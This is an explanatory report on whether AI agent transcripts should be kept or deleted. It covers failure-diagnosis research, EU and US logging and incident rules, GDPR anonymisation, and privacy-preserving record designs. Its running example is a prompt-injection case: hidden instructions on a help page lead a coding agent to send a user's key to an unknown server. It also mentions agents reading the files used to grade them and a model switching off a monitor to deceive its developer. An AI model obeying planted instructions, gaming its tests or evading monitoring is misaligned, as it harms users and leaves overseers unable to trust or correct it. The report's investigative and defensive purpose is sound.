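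Diagnosis is difficult partly because failed runs contain many mistakes. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 mistakes, or nearly eight per run, and only one in each run was critical. The agents had later repaired 62 percent of the others. Even if a record labelled every mistake perfectly, an investigator would still have several candidates for the critical one. The investigator would also need to know which mistakes the agent had repaired, and that may depend on what a later message said.

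Early mistakes can also be harder to find. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the model found 52 percent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run, but only 8 percent of those in the first third. Early mistakes often have no visible effect until much later. Stronger models may find more of them, but they can't recover evidence that is missing from the record.

### Explaining the failure

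The outcome of a run is weak evidence of why the run failed. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examined 216 failed runs in which agents had to analyse sensor data from buildings and heating systems. In 123 of them, the final answer passed its check, but the agent had made a mistake along the way, such as looking up the wrong sensor. Checking the final answer alone revealed every recorded failure in only 14 runs, or 6.5 percent. In the other 202, at least one failure showed up only in the tool calls and other linked records.

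A program produced these results by comparing each run with a list of requirements. More records allow more checks, so the fuller record was bound to do at least as well, and only the size of the gap is interesting. Labels would close some of the gap because they could show that an agent had skipped a step, though not that it had read the wrong sensor. In 1,103 checks of data quality, the sensor's exact identifier appeared in every record of the tool's arguments, but in only 402 of the dialogues and 106 of the final answers.

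Human readers can miss such failures even when they have much of the text. Two reviewers read the dialogue and tool results of 87 runs without seeing the program's verdicts. Both considered the agent's answers valid in 30 of the 31 runs that the program had marked as failures. They judged selected answers rather than every requirement, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but an investigator who read the same way would have closed most of those cases.

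More text doesn't always produce a better explanation, though. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five systems of cooperating agents. They compared the raw records with a condensed version that had one line per step, including its name, duration, output size and a short preview of the text. The strongest model named the right fault in 24.8 percent of faulty runs when given the condensed version and 21.6 percent when given the raw records. Guessing would give about 9 percent. Analysing the condensed version cost $1.91, compared with $16.45 for the raw records.

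Both scores are too low to show that a condensed record is enough, and the previews still contained text. The differences between faults are more informative. The model's top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of 25 runs when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only one of 25 when a safety check wrongly approved a request. Label sequences would probably have the same weakness, because a label such as "check passed" looks the same whether the approval was right or wrong.

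Diagnosis can depend more on which text is kept than on how much. Duan and colleagues' program identified a record as containing the error, then diagnosed the type of error from that record alone, which typically held about a fifth of the text. It got the component, step and type all right in 77.5 percent of runs, compared with 69.3 percent when it diagnosed the type from the full text. Apparently, including an error's later consequences can make the error itself harder to diagnose.

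These percentages are probably too optimistic for real incidents. According to *BLADE* (2026), some fields in the benchmark give away the planted error, including in 636 of 811 runs of one system. RecordRoute found the right step only 27 percent of the time on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. It also had to read every record to decide which one mattered, so a company couldn't use it to discard most of a transcript without first analysing all of it.

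Zhu and Pu found a similar pattern when they removed one kind of information at a time. The models never found the origin without the text of the faulty decision, but they still found it in 81 to 100 percent of faulty runs without the much broader category of tool inputs, results and changes of state. This suggests that, for the leaked-key session, a short extract from the poisoned page might be more useful than all the code the agent read.

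A precise description of the symptom can also make up for a missing log. In a small test with ten faulty data pipelines, *DataTrace* (2026) withheld the build log but told the model exactly which test had failed. The model's accuracy in locating the cause only fell from 0.43 to 0.42. Accuracy fell sharply in another test that also made the description of the symptom generic, as in "user objects" instead of "user asks why the agent sent the key to an unknown server".

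Labels help more when they are added to the text than when they replace it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that maps how steps in a run influenced each other and lets a model check the map against the original log. The system raised the share of correctly located steps from 46.4 to 55.2 percent.

Partial records can also lead models to give confident but unfounded explanations. Zhu and Pu tested models on pairs of runs that had different origins but identical visible records, so the only correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named an origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5 percent. When instructed to rule out the alternatives first, GPT-5.5 named an origin in 38.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in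 13.9 percent and Claude Opus 5 in none, but DeepSeek and Qwen still did so every time.

Those records were fairly detailed. When Zhu and Pu removed almost everything, none of the five models named an origin. A record that looks complete but lacks the decisive text may therefore mislead an automated investigator more than one that is obviously incomplete. A label sequence with a category name for every step could easily look complete in this way.

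*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agents' logs and concludes that even detailed logs don't necessarily contain enough evidence. It also warns that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. For example, two companies could both report "credential read" when one counts only passwords and the other counts any settings file.

It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety test, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This could have revealed to the models that they were being tested. Researchers noticed it only later, and they could not have noticed it if the record had contained only "tool error".

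### Telling tasks apart

Records without a transcript can still be very good at showing what kind of work an agent was doing. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models, and reduced every run to counts of the commands, files and servers involved. They compared runs by the proportions of these items. For one kind of item, the similarity of runs a and b is

Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

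where pₐ and p_b are an item's share in each run. Suppose one run opens an invoice file three times and a settings file once, while another opens each of them twice. The sum of the smaller shares is 0.5 + 0.25, the sum of the larger ones is 0.75 + 0.5, and the similarity is 0.6.

In 92.2 percent of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set that included runs of a different task. The test was fairly easy because the researchers chose the other task for having the most dissimilar instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method could pick one task out of thousands. File and server names also helped. With commands alone, the method failed to separate 8 of the 77 tasks for one model, compared with 4 when it used everything.

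This ability helps investigators because unusual runs stand out. Two of the researchers used the summary to review 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. They flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task, and in six of those the agent had read the files used to grade it. Whenever they couldn't tell from the summary why an agent had done something, they opened the transcript.

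The same ability is a privacy risk. If runs of the same task resemble each other, an outsider who can guess what the accounting firm asked for could give the same agent that task several times and look for the closest match in a published file. Most outsiders would otherwise have nothing to compare with a session's record. The match would identify a task rather than a person, but it could still point to the firm if few others used that agent to repair an invoice script in March.

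Coarse labels should make such a match harder, since many short sessions share the same sequence, but Bühler and colleagues didn't test labels or try to identify users. One set of labelled sessions would be enough to measure both how often an analyst finds the cause of a failure and how often an outsider finds the right user. Repeating the test with longer and shorter lists of labels would show how much diagnosis improves for each loss of privacy.

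## What do law and company policy require to be kept or deleted?

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Most sessions fall outside the logging rules, so how long a transcript remains available to investigators usually depends on the AI company's own terms.

### Logs under the AI Act

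The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purposes of the logs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, include spotting situations where the system may present a risk and monitoring it after release.

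The Act's logging articles state a purpose for logs, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles don't prescribe any fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A provider could therefore argue that a label sequence is enough. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where logs must include the input data that led to a match, so the legislators did ask for content where they particularly wanted it.

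Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that this minimum does not apply if other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.

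In the running example, the coding agent that repairs an invoice script is probably not a high-risk system, in which case neither the developer nor the accounting firm would have to keep any log under these articles. If the firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, both might have to keep logs.

These duties also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

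### Reports of serious incidents

Reporting rules are a weaker reason to keep transcripts, because most require an account of what happened rather than the transcript itself.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Events or content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The event and its link to the system |
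| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The event, plus the outputs and inputs that led to it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | A short description of the event |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | The event |

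Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, so the duty to report came into force before the duty to keep logs. The scope of the reporting duty is unclear in the meantime, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, triggers the duty to report. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent falls outside Article 73 unless it causes such harm. Even for a high-risk system, the theft of a key that nobody had used might not have to be reported.

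A provider must report an incident once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. Labels might be enough to establish this, because "credential read, data sent outside" shows that the agent sent something out just before the theft. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the findings until it has told the authorities. This rule preserves the system as evidence, but no similar rule covers the transcript.

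The code of practice comes closest to requiring companies to keep content. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and their reports should include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. A company couldn't write that description if it had kept only labels. Under the code, signatories should also keep incident documentation for at least five years. Pustozerova and colleagues add that, according to the code, nobody can gather everything about an incident after the fact.

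The state laws cover much rarer events. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

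New York's final version adopts the same definition. The leaked key fits none of the four.

An incident report under SB 53 includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require developers to keep users' sessions, but a developer may need the text of those sessions to know whether it has anything to report. A sequence of labels could show that an agent switched off a monitor, but probably not that it did so to deceive anyone.

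### The duty to delete

Two GDPR principles favour deletion. Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applies this to training data in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), where it tells companies to collect only the information they need. Storage limitation prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

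Neither principle sets a fixed retention period, so much depends on how a company defines its purpose for keeping data. A developer would probably struggle to justify keeping every transcript indefinitely in case of an unforeseen kind of incident. Keeping transcripts of sessions that a monitor had flagged would be easier to defend. Users can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A statutory duty to log would be such an obligation. No such duty covers ordinary coding agents, so the developer has to rely on a weaker argument, usually that its interest in security outweighs the user's interest in privacy.

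The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so it does not limit how long a developer can keep an anonymous label sequence or who can receive it. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) says that promptly anonymising data and deleting the source counts in a company's favour when it has to weigh its interests against its users'. Companies get no similar credit for keeping evidence that might later help an investigator.

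### When is a record anonymous?

The consultation on the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines reduce the legal test to two questions: does the information relate to a person, and can somebody identify that person? If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous.

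Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. "User objects" relates to the programmer through its content, because it describes something the programmer did. "File read" describes the agent, but it could still relate to the programmer if the employer used the record to decide who was to blame. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it does not cover the accounting firm.

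A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The test covers only methods that somebody is reasonably likely to use, which excludes any that are impossible, illegal, or take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB doesn't treat a promise in a contract as equivalent to a legal ban. It also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and it expects AI agents to keep reducing the time and cost of identification.

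The guidelines offer three technical checks. A dataset that passes all three is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the company has to examine the failure further, because the data may still be anonymous.

"No Record Isolation" means no combination of values is unique to one person. Long agent sessions would nearly always fail this test, and so would many short ones with a rare label. "No Linkage" means nobody can match a record to other data about the same person. Label sequences are more likely to pass this test, since few people keep a second account of an agent's steps, but the firm's network log could be enough to make them fail. "No Inference" means nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an identifiable person. Four matching records could fail this test if they all showed a leaked credential and came from accountants who work alone.

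If one person in a file is identifiable and the company doesn't handle that person's record separately, the company has to treat the entire file as personal data. The guidelines also define a record as everything known to relate to the same individual, so ten sessions joined by a user number would count as one long record in the checks.

### EDPS v SRB

The answer can depend on who holds the data. The leading case involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After a Spanish bank failed, the SRB invited comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their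 comments.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the main findings of the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 4 September 2025. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, and that coded data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. But it also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte, the recipient, could identify anyone.

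Similarly, a developer that plans to send label sequences to an incident database would have to tell its users, when it collects their data, who will receive the sequences. This would apply even though the sequences may be anonymous to the people who run the database.

The legal definition of personal data hasn't changed since the ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it by amending the GDPR, so that data that could identify somebody would not necessarily be personal data. The proposal is part of a different omnibus from the one that delayed the AI Act's deadlines. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the changes were still only planned in mid-November, according to *Digitaler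 Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

### The developer's copy and the regulator's copy

If the developer stores the six labels from the leaked-key session, with "March" and "small accounting firm", and also keeps the transcript, it can use the labels to find the transcript and see whose account it came from. This makes the labels personal data for the developer, however coarse they are. The programmer can ask for a copy, and the developer has to delete the labels when it no longer needs them.

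Deleting the transcript may not be enough to change this. If the developer still has server logs that show which tools each account used and when, it could probably work out which customer the sequence belongs to. The record begins to look anonymous from the developer's side only once the developer has deleted or separated those logs too.

Suppose a regulator receives the same six labels. The closest example in the EDPB's guidelines is a media company that shares stripped-down information with a local authority and keeps the originals on its own servers. The law forbids the authority to break into those servers, so the information is anonymous for the authority. Criminals who intercepted the information could also steal the originals, because the company's security was out of date, so it would not be anonymous for them.

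An AI regulator differs from that local authority if it can order the developer to hand over more information. The EDPB considers it "objectively clear" that a legal route to additional information counts as a means reasonably likely to be used. The AI Act lets authorities demand logs from providers of high-risk systems. A regulator with this power could probably identify the programmer while the developer held the transcript, so it should treat the labels as personal data. If the developer had destroyed the transcript and everything else that pointed to the account, the labels might be anonymous for both of them, since the regulator would have nothing further to demand.

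Publication is harder to reconcile with anonymity. If the regulator is likely to pass the record to somebody who may be able to identify the programmer, the record counts as personal data for the regulator too. The EDPB lists colleagues, friends and neighbours among the people whose knowledge may make someone identifiable. In one of its examples, a table of patient data at a research institute counts as anonymous partly because people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to see it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a public incident database, because people who know the programmer could read it.

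### What companies keep

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let people delete their chats, but each had exceptions that mattered for investigations. Companies revise these terms often.

When a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removed it from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it had already separated the text from the account or had a security or legal reason to keep it. For businesses that built on its models, OpenAI normally kept logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs could contain both the text and the output of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible malware".

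Anthropic deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting them. If users allowed it to train on their chats, it could keep undeleted chats for up to five years. If its classifiers flagged prompts and replies as violations of its usage policy, it could keep them for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

For the last five of those seven years, Anthropic could therefore hold a score without the text it was based on. Such a score is an abstracted record in everyday use. It gives the user little privacy if it stays linked to an account, as it presumably must if Anthropic wants to recognise repeat offenders. Without the text, no one could check whether the classifier had been right.

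By default, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months, and users could choose a shorter or longer period. But chats that human reviewers had read could remain for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. An investigator would have the text of those chats but no easy way to find the victim, and the text might still identify its author.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI developer doesn't store their prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. If the accounting firm had such a contract, the developer might have only one warning label from 9 March. The firm would have to rely on records on its own machines.

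### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their work, and worried that users were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

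OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, whose text OpenAI wasn't storing. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved.

The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The users weren't parties to the case, and most had nothing to do with the *Times*. Label sequences would have been almost useless to the publishers, because a label such as "question answered" doesn't show whether the answer copied an article.

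Litigants also use stored chats in cases that have nothing to do with AI failures. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about his father's remarks on a possible settlement. A *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, though much of the evidence gathered in lawsuits never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

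These numbers are small for a service with so many users, but they weaken the assurance that a developer would use stored transcripts only to investigate incidents. The developer can hold its own staff to that purpose, but it cannot hold a judge to it.

### When the harm comes to light too late

Retention periods run from the day a company records a session, but reporting deadlines run from the day it learns of the harm, so nothing ensures that the evidence still exists by then.

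If the programmer deleted the session on 10 March, a company with a 30-day limit would have erased it by 9 April, before a client received a forged invoice in mid-April. Under a six-month rule, the transcript could last until early September if the log contained any text, but not until the firm's annual audit the following January.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a six-month retention period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up in small steps. If an instruction planted in an agent's memory in January took effect only in September, the record of the January session might already have been deleted, even though the September record would still exist.

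How much the limit matters depends on how quickly people notice harm, and there is no good general figure for that. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people discover half of all leaks within three months, and half of the remainder in each further three months. They would then discover a quarter of leaks after a six-month log had expired, and about 80 percent after a 30-day log had expired.

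The code of practice's five-year retention period doesn't close this gap, because it covers the documentation that a company gathers once it knows about an incident. Similarly, a legal hold can stop further deletion but can't recover a transcript that the company erased before anybody complained.

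## Which ways of keeping records protect users and still allow an investigation?

A company has options between publishing a transcript and destroying it. It could keep transcripts for only a month, redact the private parts, lock them so that nobody can open them alone, or answer investigators' questions without handing over any text. To compare these designs, it helps to ask who could identify the user, what an investigator could still find out, and what happens if somebody steals the records, a court demands them, or the harm comes to light months later.

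*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests two ways to limit access. A company can share less detail, by giving out only totals or records without identities. It can also share fewer records, by releasing only those that match an approved search or specific ones that an investigator has a compelling reason to see. After the leaked key, for instance, the public might see monthly totals, other companies might see the six labels, and an investigator might see the programmer's transcript once an independent adjudicator had agreed. Access rules don't prevent theft, however, so privacy also depends on what the company stores.

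### Labels with a transcript that expires

Keeping only labels best protects users against thieves and courts, because there is no text left to steal or demand. But an investigator could then never learn which of the three explanations for the leaked key was right.

Companies can also easily store more than they intend. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source program that saves each agent run as a folder of files and can seal the folder against tampering. Its lowest recording level, "minimal", is meant to keep only metadata, but in the October 2026 version it still stores the full text of prompts and replies. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges this and advises companies to treat the program as one that stores prompts.

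A compromise is to keep the labels for a long time and the transcript for a short time. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs further investigation. The labels can be used to flag which transcripts to keep longer. In the example, a rule that matches "credential read, data sent outside" would block deletion of the programmer's transcript on 9 March.

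Suppose a developer has a million sessions a month, of which 100 leak a credential. If the rule catches 90 of the leaks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sessions, it freezes about 10,100 transcripts. The developer can delete the other 99 percent on time, but fewer than one in a hundred of the frozen transcripts contain a leak. The developer also deletes the transcripts of the ten missed leaks after a month, unless somebody complains first.

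Ezell and colleagues would also keep logs longer in riskier settings, even when nobody has reported an incident. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's accounts. Incidents are more likely in these settings, but users would also be unhappy to have a company store these sessions. Companies have no logs to freeze for customers with zero-retention contracts, so they suggest being strict about who qualifies for one.

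Freezing one session may not be enough if an attacker planted the instruction in an earlier one. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question how much activity before and after an incident a company has to log.

A freeze on deletion harms other users if it covers too many records. In NovaFabric, a legal hold blocks deletion even if an operator tries to force it. Each hold applies to a whole registry rather than a single session, so one open investigation postpones every request to erase personal data.

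### Redacting the text

Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports. A company could go further and keep only the redacted version. Redacting the leaked-key transcript would remove the key and the names of the programmer and the firm, but leave the text of the help page and the agent's reasoning, which might be enough to tell the three explanations apart.

Automatic redaction misses some sensitive data. NovaFabric scans its files for secrets, then scans the result again, but both scans look only for known patterns. The documented gaps include passwords, several cloud providers' key formats and personal data in general, which needs a separate masking tool. The scanner would therefore remove the accounting firm's key only if it recognized the key's format.

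Redaction can also remove too much. To find out whether the agent mistook a made-up address for a real one, an investigator has to compare the address in the sample script with the one in the agent's message. If the redacted transcript shows both as "[address]", the comparison is impossible. Numbered placeholders solve this, because "[address 1]" in both places indicates a match. The numbering should restart in each session, or it could link one user's sessions.

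Even careful redaction leaves the subject matter visible, and Wen and Li's agents could identify some people from Anthropic's redacted interviews. Clients of a small accounting firm might just as easily recognise a script for uploading the firm's invoices.

### Splitting the key

Encryption hides the whole transcript without destroying it, and anyone who holds the key can read it. If the developer holds the key, a thief who gets into the developer's systems may find both the transcript and the key. Split-key storage divides the key between organisations so that none of them can open the transcript alone.

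The simplest way to split a key uses random bits. Suppose the key is 1011. The developer picks a random string, 0110, and gives it to an independent body. The developer also compares the random string with the key, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. The developer keeps 1101 and erases the key. Comparing 0110 with 1101 in the same way recovers the key. Either of these two strings is useless alone, because it is compatible with all sixteen possible keys.

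With this method, the transcript is lost if any one part is lost. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that avoids this problem by allowing any two of three parts to recover the key. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the parts are the next three points on the line, at heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through only one of them could cross the axis anywhere. The developer, the accounting firm and an independent body could hold one part each.

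Every session needs its own key, or the key to one transcript would open them all. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that encrypts every step of an agent's work separately. An auditor investigating three steps out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others. However, the prototype calculates the keys for each batch of steps from a batch key, and calculates all the batch keys from a single master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. The prototype doesn't split its keys between companies, so a court would have to order only one company to hand them over.

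Destroying an encryption key can also effectively delete data, provided nobody has another copy of the text. NovaFabric can encrypt the personal details it detects with a key for each person, then destroy that key on request. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting the key to a single step does not make its data unrecoverable, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the step's key. Anyone with the master secret can use the same formula to recalculate the batch key.

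Splitting a key doesn't stop the developer from keeping a second copy of the text, which it handles while the model is working, so users have to trust it not to. The key holders also have to be independent, because splitting the key changes little if the developer appoints both of them. NovaFabric requires two people to approve certain actions, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili similarly notes that this protection is only as strong as the operator's list of whose signature counts.

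Split keys would also make it much harder to search old transcripts, as Anthropic did to find its break-ins, because the company would need a second part of the key for each transcript.

### Answering questions without releasing the text

An investigator may not need to read the transcript at all. Three yes-or-no questions could probably settle the cause of the leaked key:

- Did the help page contain instructions addressed to AI agents?
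- Did the address that received the key appear in the page's sample script?
- Did the programmer ask the agent to send anything to support?

The developer could read the transcript, or have a model read it, and return only the answers. The closest thing in use is Anthropic's pilot, which gave outside researchers only categories and percentages.

Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy for protecting totals. It would suit a count of the agents that opened the poisoned page, but it rules out reliable answers about the programmer's session alone. A reviewer must therefore decide which questions about a single incident to allow.

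The reviewer has to watch the number of questions as well as their content, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish a million possibilities. An investigator could reconstruct a secret key of 20 characters, each from a set of 64, with 120 yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the first character is in the first half of the set.

The developer also has a stake in the answers, and might answer carelessly or dishonestly if its own software was at fault. An adjudicator could check some answers against the transcripts, though that means letting another person read them.

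Queries also don't protect users' text from theft or court orders, because the full text has to stay in storage as long as somebody might query it. Chan and colleagues warn that governments and the companies that run agents could use such information for surveillance. One safeguard they mention is a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

### The leaked-key session under each design

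In the table's scenario, a client of the accounting firm first complains in October. In the second design, the developer deletes unflagged transcripts after 30 days. All other records last for a year.

| Design | Who could identify the programmer | What an investigator could learn | After a theft | After a court order | When the client complains in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Colleagues, clients or the employer, if they see the record | The order of the steps, but not the cause | The thief has six labels | The developer has no text to hand over | The labels remain, but the cause is lost |
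| Labels, with a transcript that expires unless flagged | The same people from the labels, and the developer's staff from the transcript | The cause, if something flagged the session in time | The thief has recent and frozen transcripts | The court can demand those transcripts and stop further deletion | The transcript survives only if the developer froze it |
| Redacted transcript | Also anyone who recognises the script, perhaps with an AI agent's help | Probably the cause, unless redaction removed the clue | The thief has the redacted text | The court gets the redacted text | The redacted text remains |
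| Transcript under split keys | Nobody from the locked text, unless two key holders cooperate | The cause, once two key holders agree | The thief can't read the text without a second part of the key | The court has to reach two key holders | The transcript remains if two parts of the key do |
| Private queries | The developer's staff, and outsiders if the answers reveal too much | The cause, if the investigator asks the right questions | The thief has the full transcript | The court can demand the full transcript | The developer can still answer questions |

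A company could combine these designs by leaving recent transcripts searchable for 30 days and splitting the keys only for the frozen ones. Investigators could begin with labels and yes-or-no questions, and ask the key holders to open a transcript only if the cause was still unclear. This would protect most of the 10,100 frozen sessions from unnecessary reading, but it wouldn't help with a leak that nobody flagged within those 30 days.

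### Proving that nobody changed the record

In most of these designs, the record stays with a company that may be to blame for the incident. A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check later that the company hasn't altered a text, without seeing the text now. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A basic version works like this:

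1. On 9 March, the developer calculates the hash of the transcript.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere it can't change it later, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.
3. In October, it gives the transcript to an investigator.
4. The investigator calculates the hash again. If the result matches the published one, the text is the same as on 9 March.

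A hash hides the text only if nobody can guess it. If the developer publishes a hash of the six labels, a laptop can hash all of the roughly three million possible sequences within seconds and find the match. The same attack works on a hashed date or phone number.

The remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, keep the number secret, and reveal it later along with the text. If the number has 128 bits, someone making a trillion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every number with even one sequence of labels.

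Guessing the text behind a hash works only when there are few candidates, so a hash can't bring back a deleted transcript. There are vastly more possible texts of a million characters than there are hashes, so countless texts share each hash, and the hash doesn't show which one was real. This limits NovaFabric when it reruns an agent's program with recorded results. If it stored only the hash of a tool's result, it has no result to return to the program. A developer that deletes a transcript should also delete the random number, so that nobody can use the published hash to test guesses about the text.

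Agent Flight Recorder applies commitments to each step an agent takes. Every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an entry breaks its link to the next one. The recorder groups entries into batches of, say, 100. It combines their hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. It then combines that hash with the one from the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the company needs to reveal only that entry and a few hashes.

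In tests on an artificial log of 10,000 entries, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Publishing the hashes mattered most when a company kept two versions of a log and showed them to different people. Each version looked consistent by itself, and the system detected the false one only by using the published hashes. The estimated cost was $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a blockchain may be unnecessary if the parties already trust the same auditor or timestamp service.

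A valid hash doesn't prove that the record was true or complete to begin with. An agent's action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an attacker who has taken over the computer can write false entries with valid hashes.

The recorder can encrypt the contents of each step, but its log entries still show tool names and times. Together these form a label sequence with exact times, which is much more identifying than a sequence without times. The entries don't go on the blockchain, but an auditor or a thief could read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues also don't describe adding a secret random number before hashing a step's contents, so someone with the entries might be able to guess the contents of a very predictable step.

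Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that this text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that model providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Pustozerova and colleagues, however, want companies to save the reasoning text.

In the case of the leaked key, the recorder could show that the help page contained a hidden instruction, because the recorder logs what tools return. It couldn't show whether the agent mistook the instruction for the programmer's or knew it came from someone else and followed it anyway. METR and Anthropic relied on reasoning text to answer questions like this in their investigations.

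### How aviation separates the two aims

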